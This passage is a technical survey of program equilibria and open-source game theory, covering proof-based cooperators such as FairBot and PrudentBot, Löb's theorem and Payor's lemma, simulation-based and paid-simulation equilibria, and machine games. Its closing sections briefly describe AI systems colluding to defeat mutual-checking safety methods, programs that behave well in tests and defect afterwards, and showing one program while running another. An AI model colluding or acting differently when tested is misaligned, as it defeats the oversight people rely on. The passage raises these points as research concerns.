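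Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it might seem that neither would find one and both would defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

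1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately. So □(A and B) implies A and B.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem stopped an agent from approving its successor because the agent needed to prove □φ → φ for many statements φ, including false ones. The FairBots need this implication for only one statement, and their own code makes the implication true.

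The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems share enough to prove the steps above. But each FairBot has to predict the other's particular action. This requirement is easy to accept when there are only two possible actions, but it would not satisfy the Vingean principle, which is meant for trustees whose choices the trustor cannot foresee.

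FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill, to which the host owes no favour in return. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
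- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot. It has to look for the second proof, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

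No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

### Proof searches with a limit

FairBot as defined so far could search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters". Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(*k*) about a number *k*, and a computable function *f* that grows fast enough:

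If the system proves that □_f(k) p(*k*) → p(*k*) for every *k*, then it proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some number.

Let p(*k*) be "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". The theorem implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough. With a small limit, they run out of space before reaching the proof, and defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a very large limit would do, and that all of them gave the wrong answer at first.

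The result also applies to agents with different programs. Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, searching up to a length limit that is higher for opponents with longer code. Any two fair agents cooperate if their limits are high enough. However, searching for proofs within a length limit can still take an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 characters, so a program could not try them all.

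Two programs that cooperate when their proof searches fail can still end up defecting against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare bounded FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. Since two FairBots with a large enough proof-length limit cooperate, two CupodBots with the same limit defect.

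The same symmetry implies that the two programs take opposite actions when they meet, which resolves an open problem. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever their shared limit. CupodBot cooperates because it finds no short enough proof that FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean, using a particular proof system in which the two actions play symmetrical roles.

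### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem that produces the same kind of cooperation with a shorter proof. Writing ⊢ for "the system proves", Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. The lemma is that if a group cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy, then it cooperates.

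1. The statement x implies □x → x, because a conditional is true whenever its second part is true.
2. The system proves step 1, so it also proves that □x implies □(□x → x). A group that provably cooperates is provably trustworthy.
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Combining this with step 2, □x implies x, so the group is trustworthy.
4. The system has now proved □x → x. It therefore also proves □(□x → x), so the group is provably trustworthy.
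5. By the assumption again, x follows, and the group cooperates.

To use the lemma, each member of a group can follow the rule "cooperate if you can prove □x → x". If everyone follows this rule, the assumption holds and they all cooperate, regardless of the group's size. Suppose instead that one member always defects. The system can then prove that x is false, so if it could also prove □x → x, it could prove that it never proves x, and therefore that it is consistent. It cannot prove its own consistency, so the other members find no proof of □x → x and defect too.

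Some researchers prefer Payor's lemma to Löb's theorem because it needs fewer assumptions. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability and the fact that □A implies □□A. Payor's proof uses neither and needs only that the system can prove of each of its theorems that it is provable, and that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, the lemma therefore holds in all normal modal logics, the standard family of logics that obey these two rules.

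This could matter for players who are uncertain about each other. The step from □A to □□A is where Löb's theorem failed for Armstrong's probabilistic reasoner, which knew its own probabilities only approximately. Suppose □φ in Payor's proof means "the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". Since x implies □x → x, consistent probabilities must make □x → x at least as probable as x. Step 2 therefore still holds at the same threshold, provided the system can prove that its own probabilities follow this rule. GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility. If it works, players could use it to cooperate without being certain what each other's code will do.

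### Programs that run each other

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

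Oesterheld (2018) solves this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the opponent acts against it and copies the result. Suppose ε is 5% and two such programs meet. The first will probably run the second, which will probably run another copy of the first, and so on, but at each level there is a 5% chance that the chain stops. The chain contains 20 programs on average, and more than 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so the two original programs always cooperate.

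A program that always defects gains little from the outright cooperation. Its opponent cooperates 5% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether proof-based and simulation-based programs can work together. Suppose FairBot meets Oesterheld's program. If FairBot finds a proof that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld's program then either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation. A proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate would therefore make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and FairBot will find it if its search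 limit is high enough.

Simulation is harder to use with three players. If each program has a 95% chance of simulating each of the other two, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help, because if a simulation shows the second player defecting, the first player's program can't determine whether the second player is cheating or punishing the third.

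Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many rounds of simulation each program runs. Each program runs the others with a shortened list, so they have fewer rounds left and the process ends. These programs can achieve any payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem that leave every player strictly above the minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve all of these payoffs.

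*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who can watch a simulation of their own game together, in which the simulated players may watch another simulation, and so on. If each further simulation happens with a fixed probability, the game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. Players who meet only once can then reach any outcome that the threat of future punishment would make possible in the repeated game.

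### Paying for a simulation

So far, players could read and simulate each other's programs for free. Suppose instead that Bobble shows Alice its system's code, and that she can pay a programmer 7 (thousand dollars) to simulate the system and find out whether it will cooperate. If she always did so, Bobble would always cooperate. Alice could then save the 7 by trusting the system blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect again.

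Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates Bobble five times in six and then trusts it only if it will cooperate. The rest of the time, she trusts it without simulating it.

- Simulating is worth 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 to Alice, and trusting blindly is worth 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25.
- Cooperating is worth 25 to Bobble. Defecting succeeds only when Alice trusts blindly, so it is worth 150/6 = 25.

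Both do better than if Alice walked out, although walking out remains an equilibrium if Bobble is likely enough to defect.

If the price of simulation falls from 7 to 1, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that is the rate at which Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble's defection rate falls to 1%, and Alice's expected payoff rises to 23.75. Simulation is not worthwhile above a price of 20.

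Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for almost all games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could openly commit to one action. Adding simulation to such a game creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating only slightly reduces the simulator's payoff. In other games, simulation can help one player but not the other, or harm both if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

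### Simulating a program that tosses coins

A simulation may not predict what a program will do if the program uses random numbers that the simulator cannot foresee. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, examine this case. Alice can pay to learn the probability that a robot will cooperate, but not what it will do on this occasion. The robot belongs to Bob, and the payoffs are slightly different:

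| Alice's choice | If the robot cooperates | If the robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | each gets 20 | Alice loses 100 and Bob gets 100 |
| Partial trust | each gets 10 | Alice loses 25 and Bob gets 25 |
| Walk out | neither gets anything | neither gets anything |

The first case leaves out partial trust and subtracts 2 from Alice's payoff if she simulates Bob's robot. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, so he has a reason to submit that one instead. He can go as low as 83.3%, where trusting the robot is worth exactly 0 to Alice. She is still willing to trust it after simulating, because she loses the 2 either way, but she ends up losing 2 overall. Since she can foresee this, she does not simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

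The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money in a safer bank that earns less, without the robot being able to tell. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, she prefers partial trust to full trust, which would lower Bob's payoff. Bob therefore has a reason to lower the robot's cooperation rate no further than 88.2%. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the simulation costs.

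In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time. When she does, she trusts the first robot fully and walks out on the second. Otherwise she chooses partial trust. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2.

The benefit of simulation can disappear if the robot sees how far Alice trusts it before acting. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the robot sees Alice's move first and avoids responses that are worse for both players, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. A robot that sees her move can treat her badly unless she makes the one Bob wants, so she loses the alternatives that gave her some leverage.

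### Machine games

Alice's payment for a simulation is one way computation can affect payoffs. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives a general model, the machine game, in which each player chooses a program and the payoffs depend on the programs' complexity as well as their actions. Complexity can mean running time, memory or code length.

Some of these games have no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Now suppose a player's payoff falls by 1 if their program always plays the same action, and by 2 if it randomises.

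1. Against any given opponent, some fixed action does at least as well as any random mixture.
2. Switching to that action also saves 1, so no player randomises in equilibrium.
3. If both players use fixed actions, at least one of them is not winning and could switch to the action that beats the other's. So this is not an equilibrium either.

The game can lack an exact equilibrium even if randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation leave the payoff unchanged and later steps reduce it. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times cannot produce a probability of exactly one third, because all its probabilities are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The game then has no exact equilibrium, though the players can come very close to one. Halpern and Pass prove that if computation never reduces payoffs, an equilibrium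 exists in every game of this kind with finitely many private types, outputs of bounded length, and payoffs and probabilities that a computer can calculate.

Limits on computation can also make trust possible. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. If computation doesn't reduce their payoffs, both defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

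In Halpern and Pass's model, a program can see its opponent's last move without using memory, and any memory it does use reduces its payoff. Tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but a program needs memory to count the rounds. If each round is worth 0.9 times the one before and there are 20 rounds, defecting at the end gains 2 × 0.9^20, or about 0.24. Deducting 0.25 for using memory is therefore enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium. Each player can trust the other to cooperate because the memory needed to exploit that trust would lower the other's payoff by more than defecting would raise it. If programs could see how many rounds remain without using memory, tit for tat would no longer be an equilibrium.

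If players were charged for computation, two FairBots would no longer be in equilibrium. Against a FairBot, a player could submit CooperateBot and get the same 3 without the charge for searching for a proof. The FairBot's owner could then do better by submitting DefectBot. Alice cannot always simulate Bobble's system for the same reason. CliqueBot doesn't have this problem if the charge is small, because a program that leaves out the comparison is no longer an exact copy. PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, so an opponent at least can't profit from the simplest way to skip checking, which is to cooperate unconditionally.

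### The code shown and the code that runs

These results depend on a connection between the program a player examines and the program that acts, except in machine games, where players do not examine each other's code.

| Model | What a player can learn | Assumed connection with the program that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy programs | the full text | a shared computer compares and runs the same files |
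| Proof-based programs | the full text | the players exchange their true source code |
| Programs that simulate each other | what the other program does when it runs | the simulated program is the one that plays |
| Paid simulation | the other player's action or its probability | the program can't behave differently when simulated |
| Machine games | nothing about the other's code | none |

Tennenholtz's shared computer comes closest to guaranteeing this connection, but he notes that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select. For the guarantee to hold in the trust game, Bobble would have to be unable to take the money after its program had chosen to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model.

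Duclaux and colleagues show what happens without such a connection. In their model, a program receives only a set of probabilities for what the opponent's program might be. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. If both players can do this, the program game has the same pure-strategy outcomes as the original game. Bobble could show Alice a cooperative program and run one that defects, so she would walk out.

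Partial information can still help if it reveals something about how a program will act. In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They do not assume that cooperation is desirable. Some safety methods have AI systems check one another, and the systems could defeat these methods by cooperating to conceal misconduct, so a designer might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. Testing a program also gives partial information, but a program that can distinguish tests from real interactions can behave well in the tests and defect afterwards.

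Even without deception, a fault may stop Bobble's program from doing what its code specifies. Suppose Alice has proved that the program will cooperate, but a fault disrupts it with probability p, in which case she loses her 100. Her expected gain from trusting it is 25 × (1 − p) − 100p = 25 − 125p, so she should trust it if p is below 20%. Her proof covers the code but not the computer that runs it, so she still has to estimate p.
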